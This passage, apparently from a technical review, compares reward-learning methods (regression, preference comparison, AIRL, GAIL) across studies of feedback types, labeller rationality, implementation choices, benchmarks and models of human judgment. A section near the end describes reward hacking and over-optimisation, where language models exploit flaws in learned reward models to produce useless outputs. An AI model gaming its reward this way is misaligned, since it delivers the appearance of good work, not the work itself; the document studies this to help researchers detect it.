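Regression differs from both other methods in the information it receives. Its labels are exact values of the true reward, which the EPIC distance also uses as its reference, so its training loss and its test measure nearly the same thing. Regression in this experiment is best read as a check that the network can represent the true reward. Preference comparison is more impressive because it reached a similar return from at most one bit of information per ten steps, ignoring ties. Its learned reward was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward was, but this gap is not evidence of a weaker method, because preference comparison used half as many steps and had much less information about each.

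### Ten thousand items of each kind

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used the same number of items for each kind of feedback. The ten simulated tasks comprised six with walking or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three driving tasks. For each task, the researchers recorded segments of up to 50 steps from policies at 20 stages of training, so the data ranged from clumsy to expert behaviour. A synthetic oracle then turned 10,000 segments, or 10,000 clusters of similar state-action pairs, into six kinds of feedback.

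| Feedback | What the oracle supplies | How the reward model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Squared error between the score and the segment's total predicted reward |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Bradley-Terry formula |
| Demonstration | A segment by an expert policy | Bradley-Terry formula, with the demonstration preferred to random behaviour |
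| Correction | An expert's improvement on a given segment | Bradley-Terry formula, with the correction preferred to the original |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster | Squared error on the cluster's average state and action |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two clusters | Bradley-Terry formula |

This experiment does not test AIRL, because no policy trains alongside the reward and the reward model is trained only to distinguish expert behaviour from random behaviour. That resembles AIRL's first round, when its policy still acts at random. In later rounds, AIRL's classifier has to distinguish the expert from an increasingly competent policy. The demonstrations are also unusually broad, because the expert takes over from states that half-trained policies reached and often has to recover from a bad position.

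The ratings do not correspond to the regression in PointMaze either. They apply to whole segments, as in Christiano and colleagues' early variant, and they are coarse because the oracle divides the range of returns into ten bins of equal width. If returns run from 0 to 200, segments with returns of 181 and 199 both get a 10. Descriptions are closer to step-by-step regression, since each one assigns an exact number to a single point. With 10,000 segments of 50 steps and 10,000 clusters, each number is the average of about 50 true rewards. Equal numbers of labels therefore provide unequal amounts of information. The number of comparisons is also ambiguous, because 10,000 segments can form 5,000 separate pairs or almost 50 million overlapping ones.

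Metz and colleagues froze each reward and trained new policies on it, using five data sets and five random seeds. They excluded the closest pairs from the comparisons and added no noise in the main experiment. They publish the returns for ratings, comparisons and demonstrations as learning curves, with no table of values, and describe the ordering in words:

- Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the highest returns.
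- Demonstrations did best on Swimmer, where the average expert return was 330.
- Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks.
- Some kinds matched the experts' return on three tasks, but on Swimmer and Ant performance was significantly worse than with the ground-truth reward.

The reported results show no consistent ranking of ratings, comparisons and demonstrations. Matching the expert is also a loose standard on some tasks. On Walker2d, for example, the five expert policies scored between 3,098 and 5,860.

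The strong results for descriptions are consistent with those for regression in PointMaze. Exact numbers for individual steps make good rewards when an oracle can compute them. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions would be hard to collect from people, so these results offer little guidance on which kind of feedback to ask for in practice.

The rewards learned from demonstrations correlated less with the ground truth than those learned from ratings and comparisons, yet on Humanoid, policies trained on them came close to the experts' average return of 5,818. On Ant, policies trained on rewards that correlated well with the ground truth were mediocre. Metz and colleagues infer that different types of feedback can lead to different but effective rewards. However, they measure correlation without canonicalising the rewards, so potential shaping alone could lower it.

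The Humanoid results also have a simpler possible explanation. Episodes end when the robot falls, so a fall also ends the segment. Suppose a random policy falls after 20 steps, while the expert's segment lasts the full 50. A reward of 0.1 for every step gives totals of 2 and 5, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the demonstration is preferred with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²) ≈ 0.95. A constant reward can therefore fit such data well, and a new policy trained on it learns to stay upright. A constant-reward baseline like the one Shin and colleagues used would show how much of the return requires more than a constant reward.

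An earlier trial by the same researchers suggests that the ranking also depends on the reward model. The trial used HalfCheetah, feedback on single steps and four training runs. When ensembles replaced single networks, returns for comparisons and descriptions rose to the level reached with the true reward, while returns for ratings, demonstrations and corrections fell. So a finding that one kind of feedback beats another with equal data may hold only for one type of network.

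Combining the kinds of feedback by averaging the normalised outputs of all six reward models matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d it did no better than the single kinds did on average.

### Less feedback and noisier feedback

Metz and colleagues then repeated the training with smaller random samples of the feedback, using three seeds for each amount. Results worsened for every kind of feedback, but relatively little for comparisons and noticeably for ratings and descriptions. A count of bits per item would predict the opposite. The design may partly explain this, because the rating bins and the clusters still came from the full data set. A small sample of those descriptions covers only scattered points, whereas recomputing the clusters from less data would have spread the descriptions over the whole range of behaviour.

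To compare sensitivity to errors, they used a single noise level β for all kinds of feedback, but β does something different to each:

- For ratings, it sets the spread of a random error on the ten-point scale.
- For comparisons, it perturbs the returns before the oracle compares them, so close pairs flip more often than clear ones.
- For demonstrations, it adds random errors to the recorded states and actions.

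The noise in the demonstrations is the least realistic. A person who steers badly ends up in a different place and has to continue from there, but this noise changes only the recording. Metz and colleagues concede that this assumption is simplistic.

As the noise increased, the reward models learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the ground truth than those learned from demonstrations, whose correlation had started lower. Reward models learned from descriptions were the most stable. The returns of new policies often changed surprisingly little, and moderate noise sometimes raised them. The researchers suggest that noise makes the model less likely to distinguish between nearly equal segments. Equal values of β do not mean equally careless labellers, so the experiment cannot establish which kind of feedback tolerates human error best.

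### What unlimited feedback can rule out

A different way to compare kinds of feedback is to calculate how many rewards each one rules out, without training anything. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the labeller never makes a mistake. Each preference for a trajectory ξ⁺ over another, ξ⁻, then gives one inequality,

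w · (Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0,

where w is the list of weights and Φ adds up the discounted features along a trajectory. A demonstration gives one such inequality for every alternative from the same starting state. Larian and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of weights that satisfy all the inequalities, counting only weight vectors of length 1 or less.

They prove that unlimited comparisons leave a smaller volume than unlimited demonstrations, provided the labeller can compare any two trajectories the environment allows, including ones that start in different states. The four-square maze shows why. Let the features be entering the goal G and entering the dead end C, with weights w_G and w_C whose true values are 1 and 0.

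Demonstrations of the direct path show that it is at least as good as any detour, which gives w_C ≤ 0.19 w_G, the threshold found earlier. They also show that w_G is not negative. Further demonstrations, from any square, add no new constraints. About 28 per cent of all possible directions of the weight vector satisfy both inequalities, including some that heavily penalise entering C.

A judge can also compare two trajectories that no expert would produce. The detour through C is better than staying at A for ever, so 0.729 w_G + 0.9 w_C ≥ 0, and hence w_C ≥ −0.81 w_G. This one comparison halves the remaining range to about 14 per cent. More extreme comparisons narrow it further. Reaching the goal at step t, however late, is better than moving between B and C for ever, which gives

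0.9ᵗ w_G ≥ 4.74 w_C.

As t grows, the left side shrinks towards zero, so no positive w_C satisfies every such inequality. Detours with more and more visits to C rule out negative values in the same way, leaving only the true reward and its positive multiples.

The advantage may not exist in a very small world. If there is one starting state and only two possible trajectories, a comparison and a demonstration give the same inequality. The proof also does not cover a judge who makes mistakes or a neural network with no fixed list of features.

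The order reverses with small budgets. When Larian and colleagues allowed five queries of each kind in a small grid, demonstrations left the smallest volume. A demonstration of A→B→G implies that the moves chosen at A and B were each at least as good as the three alternatives in that state. This gives six inequalities, some of them redundant, while a comparison gives only one.

The choice of queries can matter more than the kind of feedback they ask for. Larian and colleagues generated 50 small environments in each of two domains and kept ten aside for testing. When they chose queries at random in the domain with lava, most pairs of trajectories did not differ in contact with lava, so the comparisons revealed little about its large penalty. They also tested an algorithm that selects environments and queries to cover as many different inequalities as possible. With those selections, regret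 in the test environments was zero or nearly zero for every kind of feedback. The algorithm relies on a teacher who already knows the true reward, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary labeller would supply such well-chosen data. The results still support the view that coverage accounts for much of the difference between kinds of feedback.

### Labellers who make mistakes

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, drop the assumption of a perfect labeller. Their labeller chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its value), where β here measures rationality. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at high β the labeller almost always picks the best option. In simulated grid worlds, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β, even when β was the same for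 both.

The maze shows one way this can happen. Let β = 1, and take the value of a move to be the best return available after it. At A, going east is worth 0.9 and bumping into any of the three walls is worth 0.81, because it only delays the goal by a step. The demonstrator goes east with probability

e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 3e^0.81) ≈ 0.27,

hardly better than the 0.25 of a random move. A judge with the same β who compares A→B→G with two bumps at A sees totals of 1 and 0 and answers correctly with probability 0.73. The comparison puts the whole benefit of reaching the goal into one choice, while the demonstrator faces a series of small differences. At β = 50 the demonstrator goes east 97 per cent of the time and the judge is practically never wrong. Each demonstrated step can then settle up to two bits, against one for the comparison.

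Given this finding, poor demonstrations are unlikely to explain AIRL's failure in PointMaze, where the demonstrations came from the best of nine trained policies. The finding also undermines any fixed ranking of feedback types by how informative they are. A comparison that uses a near-perfect simulated expert gives demonstrations an advantage they would not have with someone who finds the task hard to perform but easy to judge.

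A learner must also assume a value of β, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating it does more harm than underestimating it. If the labeller picks an option worth d less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−βd). For d = 1, this limit is 0.37 if the learner assumes β = 1, but only 0.007 if it assumes β = 5, so a single mistake can lead the learner to reject the true reward. If the labeller makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the learner assumes.

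They address this with calibration, in which the labeller first answers a few queries about rewards the learner already knows, and the learner fits β to those answers. In simulation, a β fitted using four calibration rewards and five queries for each worked almost as well as the true value. Fitting β to human data also improved the results of a user study.

However, the danger depends on the form of the reward model. The simulations used a set of 1,000 candidate rewards, whereas a neural network trained on comparisons alone can compensate for a wrong β by changing the scale of its output, because β and the reward appear in the Bradley-Terry formula only as a product. The network can no longer do this when it has to fit both comparisons and demonstrations, because a wrong β for either gives that evidence too much or too little weight.

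## Separating the method from its implementation

Even with equal data and equal tuning, an experimenter compares two programs that each implement a method in a particular way. The formulas for AIRL and preference comparison leave many decisions to the programmer, such as how often to update the reward model, which algorithm trains the policy and what happens when an episode ends. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 such choices for the family of methods that includes AIRL and GAIL. They trained over 500,000 agents to see which choices matter, and some of their findings contradicted earlier work.

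Suppose two implementations of AIRL score 0.9 and 0.2 on a task, and the only available implementation of preference comparison scores 0.6. Whether a researcher concludes that demonstrations work better than comparisons will depend on which AIRL implementation they use. Running more random seeds would make them more confident, but the conclusion would still depend on that choice.

### Tasks that test one ability each

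*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small tasks that help locate such differences. A low score on a simulated robot task can have many causes, including poor exploration, a bug or a badly chosen learning rate. Each DERAIL task tests a single ability and is as simple as possible, so a failure points to its cause and many runs take little time. Freire and colleagues compare the tasks to unit tests, short checks that programmers write for individual parts of a program.

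*EarlyTerm* tests for a bias towards long or short episodes. The agent alternates between two states and can end the episode from the second. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. Every step earns 1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other, so staying to the end earns 10 or −10, and leaving at the first opportunity earns 2 or −2. If a program favours long episodes regardless of its data, it will do well on the first version and badly on the second.

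*Branching* tests exploration. The agent has to choose correctly between two actions ten times in a row. Any mistake leads to a dead end, and only the complete path earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes.

In *InitShift*, the expert begins at the root of a small tree and goes right twice to reach the best leaf. The learner begins on the left branch, which the expert never visited. There, going left earns 1 and going right earns −1.

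*Parabola* tests control with continuous actions. The agent moves sideways at a constant speed and has to adjust its height at each of 20 steps to follow a randomly drawn curve.

Freire and colleagues tested AIRL and preference comparison on these and other tasks, but not reward regression. They used two implementations of AIRL (Fu's original code and the version in the imitation library), three of GAIL, and only one of preference comparison, which they ran with a state-only and a state-action reward. They ran everything with 15 seeds for 500,000 steps, mostly with default settings, and gave the methods that learn from demonstrations as many expert steps as training steps. The score is the return of the co-trained policy, rescaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

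| Task | AIRL | Preference comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Branching | Generally good | Lower, and often fails to find the goal consistently |
| InitShift | Worse than random with a state-action reward, near random with a state-only one | Succeeds |
| Parabola | Near expert with imitation's program, worse than random with Fu's | Good |
| Sorting four numbers | Better with a state-action reward | Better with a state-only reward, which beat every other method that learned from demonstrations or comparisons |

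The InitShift result comes from the data rather than the implementation. The expert's demonstrations contain only the action "right", so a state-action model tends to reward that action, which is wrong on the left branch. The demonstrations never visit that branch, so better code could not extract information about it from them. Preference comparison succeeds because the judge evaluates the learner's own attempts there.

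On Parabola, by contrast, the result depends on which program is used. Both methods do well if AIRL is run with imitation's code, but preference comparison has a large advantage if AIRL is run with Fu's. Imitation's program is not always better, however. Fu's program outperformed imitation's state-action version in a task where the agent walks to a nearby goal on a large grid.

Freire and colleagues did not trace these gaps to particular lines of code. Because they left most settings at their defaults, the gaps may reflect those defaults as much as the code. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) also report in *imitation*, their paper on the library, that Fu's program supports only TRPO for training the policy. Two AIRL programs may therefore produce different results because they train the policy with different algorithms.

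### How a formula can decide the result

The GAIL implementations differ most clearly on EarlyTerm. Two matched the expert when every step earned 1 but did worse than a random policy when every step earned −1. The third, by Fu, did the reverse.

Two common ways of turning the classifier's output into a reward would produce this pattern. D is again the probability that a transition came from the expert. Some programs reward the policy with −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others with log D, which is always negative. Even if D is one half everywhere, so that the classifier provides no information about the task, the first formula gives 0.69 per step. The total is then 6.9 for staying and 1.4 for leaving, so the policy learns to stay. The second formula gives −6.9 for staying and −1.4 for leaving, so the policy learns to leave.

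In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have largely overlooked "reward assignment", the step that converts the discriminator's output, D, into a reward. AIRL's formula for this step, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative and is 0 when D is one half, so it does not have the built-in bias of formulas whose rewards always have the same sign.

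Preference comparison failed on EarlyTerm for another reason. Some runs reached the expert's score and others did no better than a random policy. The program compares segments of equal length. These comparisons cannot determine the zero point of the reward, so the model's random initial values decide whether the agent stays or leaves. Freire and colleagues attribute the failure to the implementation, which does not account for segments that end early. A program that compared whole episodes of different lengths could learn the sign of the reward, because a ten-step episode earns more than a two-step one in the first version of the task and less in the second.

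### Repairing a preference-learning program

The low scores on Branching led Freire and colleagues to a more general flaw in the same program. It takes the segments for comparison from the co-trained policy, which is trained to maximise the *predicted* reward. Suppose the reward model has correctly learned that a familiar state is worth 0.5, and the policy then reaches a new state worth 1. With no data about the new state, the model might predict 0.2. Training then steers the policy away from that state, so later comparisons rarely include it and the wrong prediction remains.

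Freire and colleagues found indirect evidence for this in a task where an agent has to reach the centre of a 7-by-7 grid. The agent observes its two coordinates and a list of random numbers, which act as distracting noise. The researchers varied the length of this list from 5 to 500, with 24 seeds and 3 million steps per run. The average return was higher with 50 random numbers than with 5, where some runs did very well and others badly. Freire and colleagues suggest that the noise kept the policy's behaviour varied, which made the comparisons more diverse. With 500, the results were steadier, but even the best runs did worse.

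They then tried three repairs:

- *Slower policy training*. A lower learning rate keeps the policy's behaviour random for longer.
- *Random actions*. When the program collects segments for the judge, the policy takes a random action 10 per cent of the time.
- *An exploration bonus*. A network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed random network, but only on the segments that the judge has compared. Its errors are large elsewhere, and the policy earns a bonus for going where they are large.

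Slower training, random actions and an exploration bonus all raised returns on Branching, though slower training helped only modestly. Random actions gave the most stable results and matched or improved on the original program on every task. The exploration bonus did badly on Parabola and on the large grid, probably because the policy spent too much time exploring.

These repairs leave the Bradley-Terry formula and the judge's answers unchanged, so part of the original program's disadvantage on Branching came from how it chose segments. Another part came from the method itself, because a judge cannot prefer a path that no segment contains, whereas a demonstration includes the whole path from the start. Even a random policy would complete the path only about 49 times in 500,000 steps, and the program would then have to select those successes for comparison.

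The flaw could not have affected preference comparison in the PointMaze study, because that study drew its segments from a fixed distribution. Freire and colleagues scored only policies trained alongside the reward functions, so the repairs may not improve the reward functions themselves. They also evaluated the repairs on the tasks that had revealed the problem, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

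### Two editions of one benchmark

Writing several methods in a shared code base can reduce the differences between their programs. The imitation library implements seven algorithms this way, including AIRL, GAIL and preference comparison. Its AIRL and GAIL programs share most of their training code and differ only in the form of the classifier. The library's developers also benchmarked them on five simulated robots with fixed-length episodes, which removes the termination bias that EarlyTerm detects.

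Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues published one set of results in 2022, with five seeds per task. imitation's *Benchmark Summary* gives a later set, with ten runs per task. The table scales the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. The 2022 scores come from rescaling the published returns. The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Task | AIRL, 2022 | AIRL, later | GAIL, 2022 | GAIL, later |
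|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.09 | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 ± 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.63 ± 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Hopper | 1.02 | 0.92 ± 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.94 ± 0.06 |
| Swimmer | 0.93 | 0.97 ± 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.85 ± 0.25 |
| Walker2d | 0.28 | 0.46 ± 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |

Between the two editions, AIRL went from near-random to near-expert performance on Ant, and from near-expert performance to 0.63 on HalfCheetah. AIRL and GAIL also switched order on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Walker2d is the only task where AIRL scored far below GAIL in both editions, so that result is the most likely to reflect a real difference between the methods.

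The two editions differ in more than their code. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, the library's published change notes, list newly tuned settings and a move to Gymnasium, a successor to the software that had provided the simulated tasks. The experts also changed. The Hopper expert's return was 2,631 in 2022, but the later figures imply a return of only about 200. A score of 1 may therefore represent quite different behaviour in the two editions.

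AIRL's success on a later version of the library's own Ant task nevertheless casts doubt on an earlier explanation for its failure. In 2022, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested that AIRL had failed on Ant because they used the standard robot, whereas Fu and colleagues had used a modified one. Tuning or software changes are more likely explanations, though the published results do not separate them.

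Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues observe in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* that most work on imitation assumes access to the true reward when tuning settings. Someone who uses AIRL because no reward function exists cannot tune this way, so ease of tuning is part of what makes a method useful. A comparison of fully tuned programs doesn't measure it. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in one experimental set-up. They mainly recommended considering non-adversarial methods, partly because adversarial training is unstable.

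The spread between runs is large even within the later edition. On HalfCheetah, the standard error of AIRL's mean is 0.41/√10 ≈ 0.13, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.92. Six runs at 0.95 and four at 0.14 would produce about the same mean and spread, so the average may describe no actual run. If two methods both had a standard deviation of 0.4, an experimenter would need about 250 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1. (The summary's combined scores are less useful than its results for individual tasks, because one of the averages for GAIL lies outside its own confidence interval.)

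### What the benchmark says about the reward

The summary lists AIRL, GAIL and two methods that copy the expert's actions, but it gives no scores for preference comparison. Readers therefore cannot use it to rank AIRL against preference comparison, even though the library contains both.

The benchmark also does not test AIRL's reward. imitation's AIRL training script evaluates the co-trained policy as soon as training ends. A separate script trains a new policy on a saved reward, and according to its description, this is a recommended way to judge the reward's quality. The benchmark summary contains no results from such retraining.

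A high score implies little about a reward, as the other rows of the summary show. Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's actions and learns no reward function, scored between 0.84 and 1.00 on the five tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 0.92, well above AIRL. AIRL's 0.98 on Ant is therefore evidence of good imitation, but its reward there could still be useless for training a new policy, as the AIRL rewards in PointMaze were.

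A low score is more informative, though not conclusive. AIRL's theory applies only once the policy acts like the expert, so the theory gives no reason to trust the reward when the policy scores 0.46 on Walker2d. A new policy trained on that reward might still do better if the original policy got stuck during training.

imitation's page on the algorithm, imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, describes its reward as more generalisable to changes in the environment's dynamics than GAIL's approach allows. The benchmark offers no evidence on this point, since it neither retrains a policy nor changes the dynamics.

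### Recent studies in shared code

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds supervised guidance from expert data to AIRL and trains new agents on the rewards learned by both versions. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. AIRL's learned reward strongly favoured pushing right, and coasting did not score highest in any state. Under the hybrid's reward, each action scored highest in some states, and a new agent trained on it learned to rock back and forth and reached the goal.

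Across the tasks, the new agents did at least as well with the hybrid reward as with AIRL's. In a million poker tournaments against a standard agent, the agent trained on the hybrid reward won overall, while the agent trained on AIRL's reward lost heavily. These are better tests of a reward than the library's benchmark. But they compare one AIRL program with an extension of it, so they don't show whether another AIRL program would have needed the extension.

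*Residual Reward Models* (2025) trains an AIRL reward for a million steps, freezes it, and uses it as the starting point for preference comparison. This design can test whether demonstrations help preference learning, but it can't show which of the two methods is better, because the second stage builds on the first.

To attribute a difference to the method, an experimenter also needs to know how much the results differ when the method stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) fits two variants of AIRL to people's decisions and compares the correlation between the two variants' rewards with the correlation between rewards from different seeds of the same variant. On held-out states, the correlation between variants was lower at every seed, so the variants differed more than runs of the same variant usually do. Potential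 shaping can lower a plain correlation, so some of this difference may not affect behaviour. The check covers only variation between seeds. Testing a second, independently written implementation of each variant would show whether the difference also exceeds the variation between implementations.

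## What small simulated environments cannot show

In PointMaze, new policies did well when trained on rewards from regression and preference comparison, and badly when trained on rewards from AIRL. This ranking may not hold elsewhere, because features of the experiment could have produced it. The experimenters knew the true reward, which was simple, and a program supplied labels without errors. There were few enough state variables for sampling to cover them, the optimiser was modest, and the test maze differed from the training maze only in the position of one wall.

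### A simple reward with exact labels

A small network could represent the PointMaze reward almost perfectly, and exact labels for single steps existed because the reward was a formula. When nobody can write the formula, people have to supply the labels, and their ratings often reflect more than the quality of the behaviour. For instance, an examiner gives both good and bad answers higher marks when the question is easy.

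Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse what such offsets do to regression. They assume that the average label for a response a in a context x, such as an exam question, is

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x),

where f is the part that the model can learn and b is an offset shared by all responses in that context. The offset cannot change which response is best. But ordinary regression has to fit it, whereas regression on the *difference* between two labels from the same context cancels it.

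Suppose the model's only input is the length of an answer. Two answers to a hard question fill 3 and 4 pages and get 3 and 4 marks. Two answers to an easy question fill 1 and 2 pages and get 5 and 6 marks. Within each question, an extra page goes with one more mark, and regression on differences gives that slope. The least-squares line through all four points has a slope of −0.6, so ordinary regression gives longer answers lower rewards, and a policy trained on those rewards would write as little as possible.

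Using differences can also make estimates noisier. If two answers to a question differ by only a tenth of a page and each mark has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the slope estimated from that pair has a standard error of √2/0.1 ≈ 14. Comparing a 1-page answer with a 4-page answer to another question reduces the standard error to √2/3 ≈ 0.47, which is a large improvement if the examiner marked both questions equally strictly. Lee and colleagues prove error bounds that reflect this trade-off. When the model comes from a finite list of candidates, the bound for difference regression has no term for the offset, but the bound for ordinary regression does. For linear models, neither method is always better.

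Their setting has one decision per context and no sequence of steps, and upper bounds do not show which method has the smaller error in a given case. The experiments they cite also have mixed results. Training on pairs beat regression in one study of mathematical reasoning and another of speech quality, but in Christiano and colleagues' Atari games neither approach consistently gave better returns. PointMaze had no offsets, the case most favourable to regression. Noticeable offsets could put preference comparison ahead, since it uses only differences.

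### Judges who do not add up rewards

The synthetic oracles described so far compare segments by their total reward, and the Bradley-Terry formula used to fit the reward model assumes that preferences depend on these totals. That assumption is therefore correct by construction. Adding noise to the oracle, as Metz and colleagues did, makes it err more often but does not change the quantity it compares.

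Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge by totals. In the four-square maze, compare a step from A to B with a bump into the wall at A. Both earn 0, so an oracle that uses totals declares a tie. A person who knows where the goal is will probably prefer the step towards it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by the *regret of a segment*, the return that its moves give away compared with optimal moves:

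regret(σ) = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

V(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q(s, a) is the best return still available after taking action a there. The step to B has regret 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the bump has regret 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The probability of preferring σ¹ is 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ¹) − regret(σ²))). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of total reward.

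To test this, researchers recruited people online to judge routes for a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Before judging routes, the participants learned these values as sums of money and drove the van themselves. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

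With the true reward and a fitted scale, the regret formula predicted the answers with a mean cross-entropy of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the participants' answers. Neither formula describes people well, although some answers were ties, on which no formula can score below 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, participants also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

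The difference affected the learned rewards, mainly when data were scarce. With about 180 preferences or more, both formulas always led to near-optimal policies. With between 18 and 91, the regret formula did so more often. But Knox and colleagues collected part of the data in a second round, which they added solely to help the total-reward formula. Without those data, that formula led to policies worse than random ones.

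This could reverse a ranking in transfer tests. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, the reward that best fits their answers is the negative regret of each step, which is the advantage function. As in the corridor with reversible controls, a state-action model can store this function as rewards for particular buttons, so a new agent would keep pressing the wrong button after the controls were reversed. Preference comparison would then have the same fault as state-action AIRL, and a successful state-only AIRL reward would transfer better than either. Researchers could easily check this by giving the PointMaze experiment an oracle that judges by regret.

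Part of the problem may lie in how researchers ask for preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of delivery task to test whether people can be led to judge segments by total reward or by regret. Showing people either quantity for each segment shifted their preferences significantly towards it. This works only where the true reward is known, so the researchers also tried two methods that do not require showing it.

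Ten people learned to calculate total reward, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten received no training. Both kinds of training strongly affected the answers. When people then judged a different task with spaceships, only the training in total reward still had a significant effect. Even so, untrained people's answers fitted regret more closely than the trained people's answers fitted total reward.

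The other method changed only the question. A control group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", while two other groups of nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers significantly towards total reward. Asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly. Human labels therefore depend partly on the interface, a factor that is absent when a synthetic oracle provides the labels.

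Answers that agreed more closely with the learner's formula did not always produce a better reward. Learning with the total-reward formula produced worse rewards from the answers of people trained to judge by total reward than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to what the trained people's answers leave undetermined about the reward. That is plausible because episodes in this task vary in length, so the reward's zero point matters.

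### More variables than samples can cover

Gleave and colleagues labelled 10 million transitions for regression in PointMaze. If a task has four variables and each is divided into ten intervals, there are 10⁴ combinations, and 10 million samples provide an average of 1,000 per combination. With twelve variables there are 10¹² combinations, and 10 million samples can cover at most one in 100,000 of them. A language model that writes 100 tokens, or word fragments, from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses.

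Regression and preference comparison may have led in PointMaze partly because their training data was broad, even though networks generalise and do not need a sample of every combination. In a larger task, regression on a fixed batch is most at risk, because no new data corrects its errors outside the batch. AIRL and preference comparison with a co-trained policy keep collecting data from the states the policy visits.

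Metz and colleagues' robot tasks and the Atari retraining test both had many more variables than PointMaze. Neither study included AIRL, so they do not show which method benefits from having more variables.

### A stronger optimiser

PPO did not find the best policy for the true reward in PointMaze, so it may also have missed policies that score highly on the regression and preference rewards but poorly on the true reward. A stronger optimiser would be more likely to find such policies and cause *over-optimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true performance stops improving and then falls.

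The same error in a reward model can do more harm when a language model's responses are optimised more strongly for reward. Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly, except that it gives the highest score to a useless kind that makes up one response in 1,000. If a user generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, it will be useless 1.6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁶). With 1,000 responses, the figure is 63 per cent. Reinforcement learning keeps raising the probability of whatever scores highest, so the language model can eventually produce the useless kind almost every time.

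*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. It says Gao and colleagues showed that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last. The survey also reports a similar failure in direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to preferences without a separate reward model.

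Over-optimisation could reverse the PointMaze order if the regression and preference rewards are wrongly high in rare states where AIRL would have lowered them. Throughout AIRL training, the policy searches for states with wrongly high rewards and the classifier lowers those rewards, though some of these corrections may be lost from the final reward. The experiments described so far do not increase the optimiser's strength step by step for all three kinds of reward.

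### Changes other than a moved wall

A reward that depends on actions can still work after a wall is moved but fail when the controls change. Regression and preference rewards that depend on actions could then do worse than a successful state-only AIRL reward, which would reverse the ranking of the methods.

The earlier tests with altered bodies used only rewards learned from demonstrations, so the ranking of the three methods under such changes is unknown. A fair comparison would give all three methods the same inputs. For example, if regression used only the state and AIRL used the state and the action, a difference in transfer could come entirely from the different inputs.

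### The case for small tasks

Small tasks nevertheless allow two checks that large systems do not. Gleave and colleagues needed the true reward to discover that AIRL produced good policies but bad final rewards. McKinney and colleagues could rule out failed training only because their two-room grid was small enough to solve exactly.

Small simulated environments also let researchers change one cause at a time. Knox and colleagues tested whether the regret formula has any advantage beyond describing people better. They generated 100 random delivery tasks and gave each formula preferences produced by its own rule, so both learners had a correct model of how the preferences were made. The regret formula still led to near-optimal policies more often at every data size, with and without noise. Its advantage must therefore lie partly in how much such preferences reveal about the reward. An experiment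 with human judges could not have separated this effect as cleanly from the formula's better description of people.

A failure in a small task is often more informative than a success. If a method fails with perfect labels and few variables, at least one cause is neither human error nor scale. But larger systems can also have advantages. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge from earlier training, which may help a reward model built on one judge responses unlike those it was trained on. A method that fails in a maze with a small, randomly initialised network could therefore do better with a language model.

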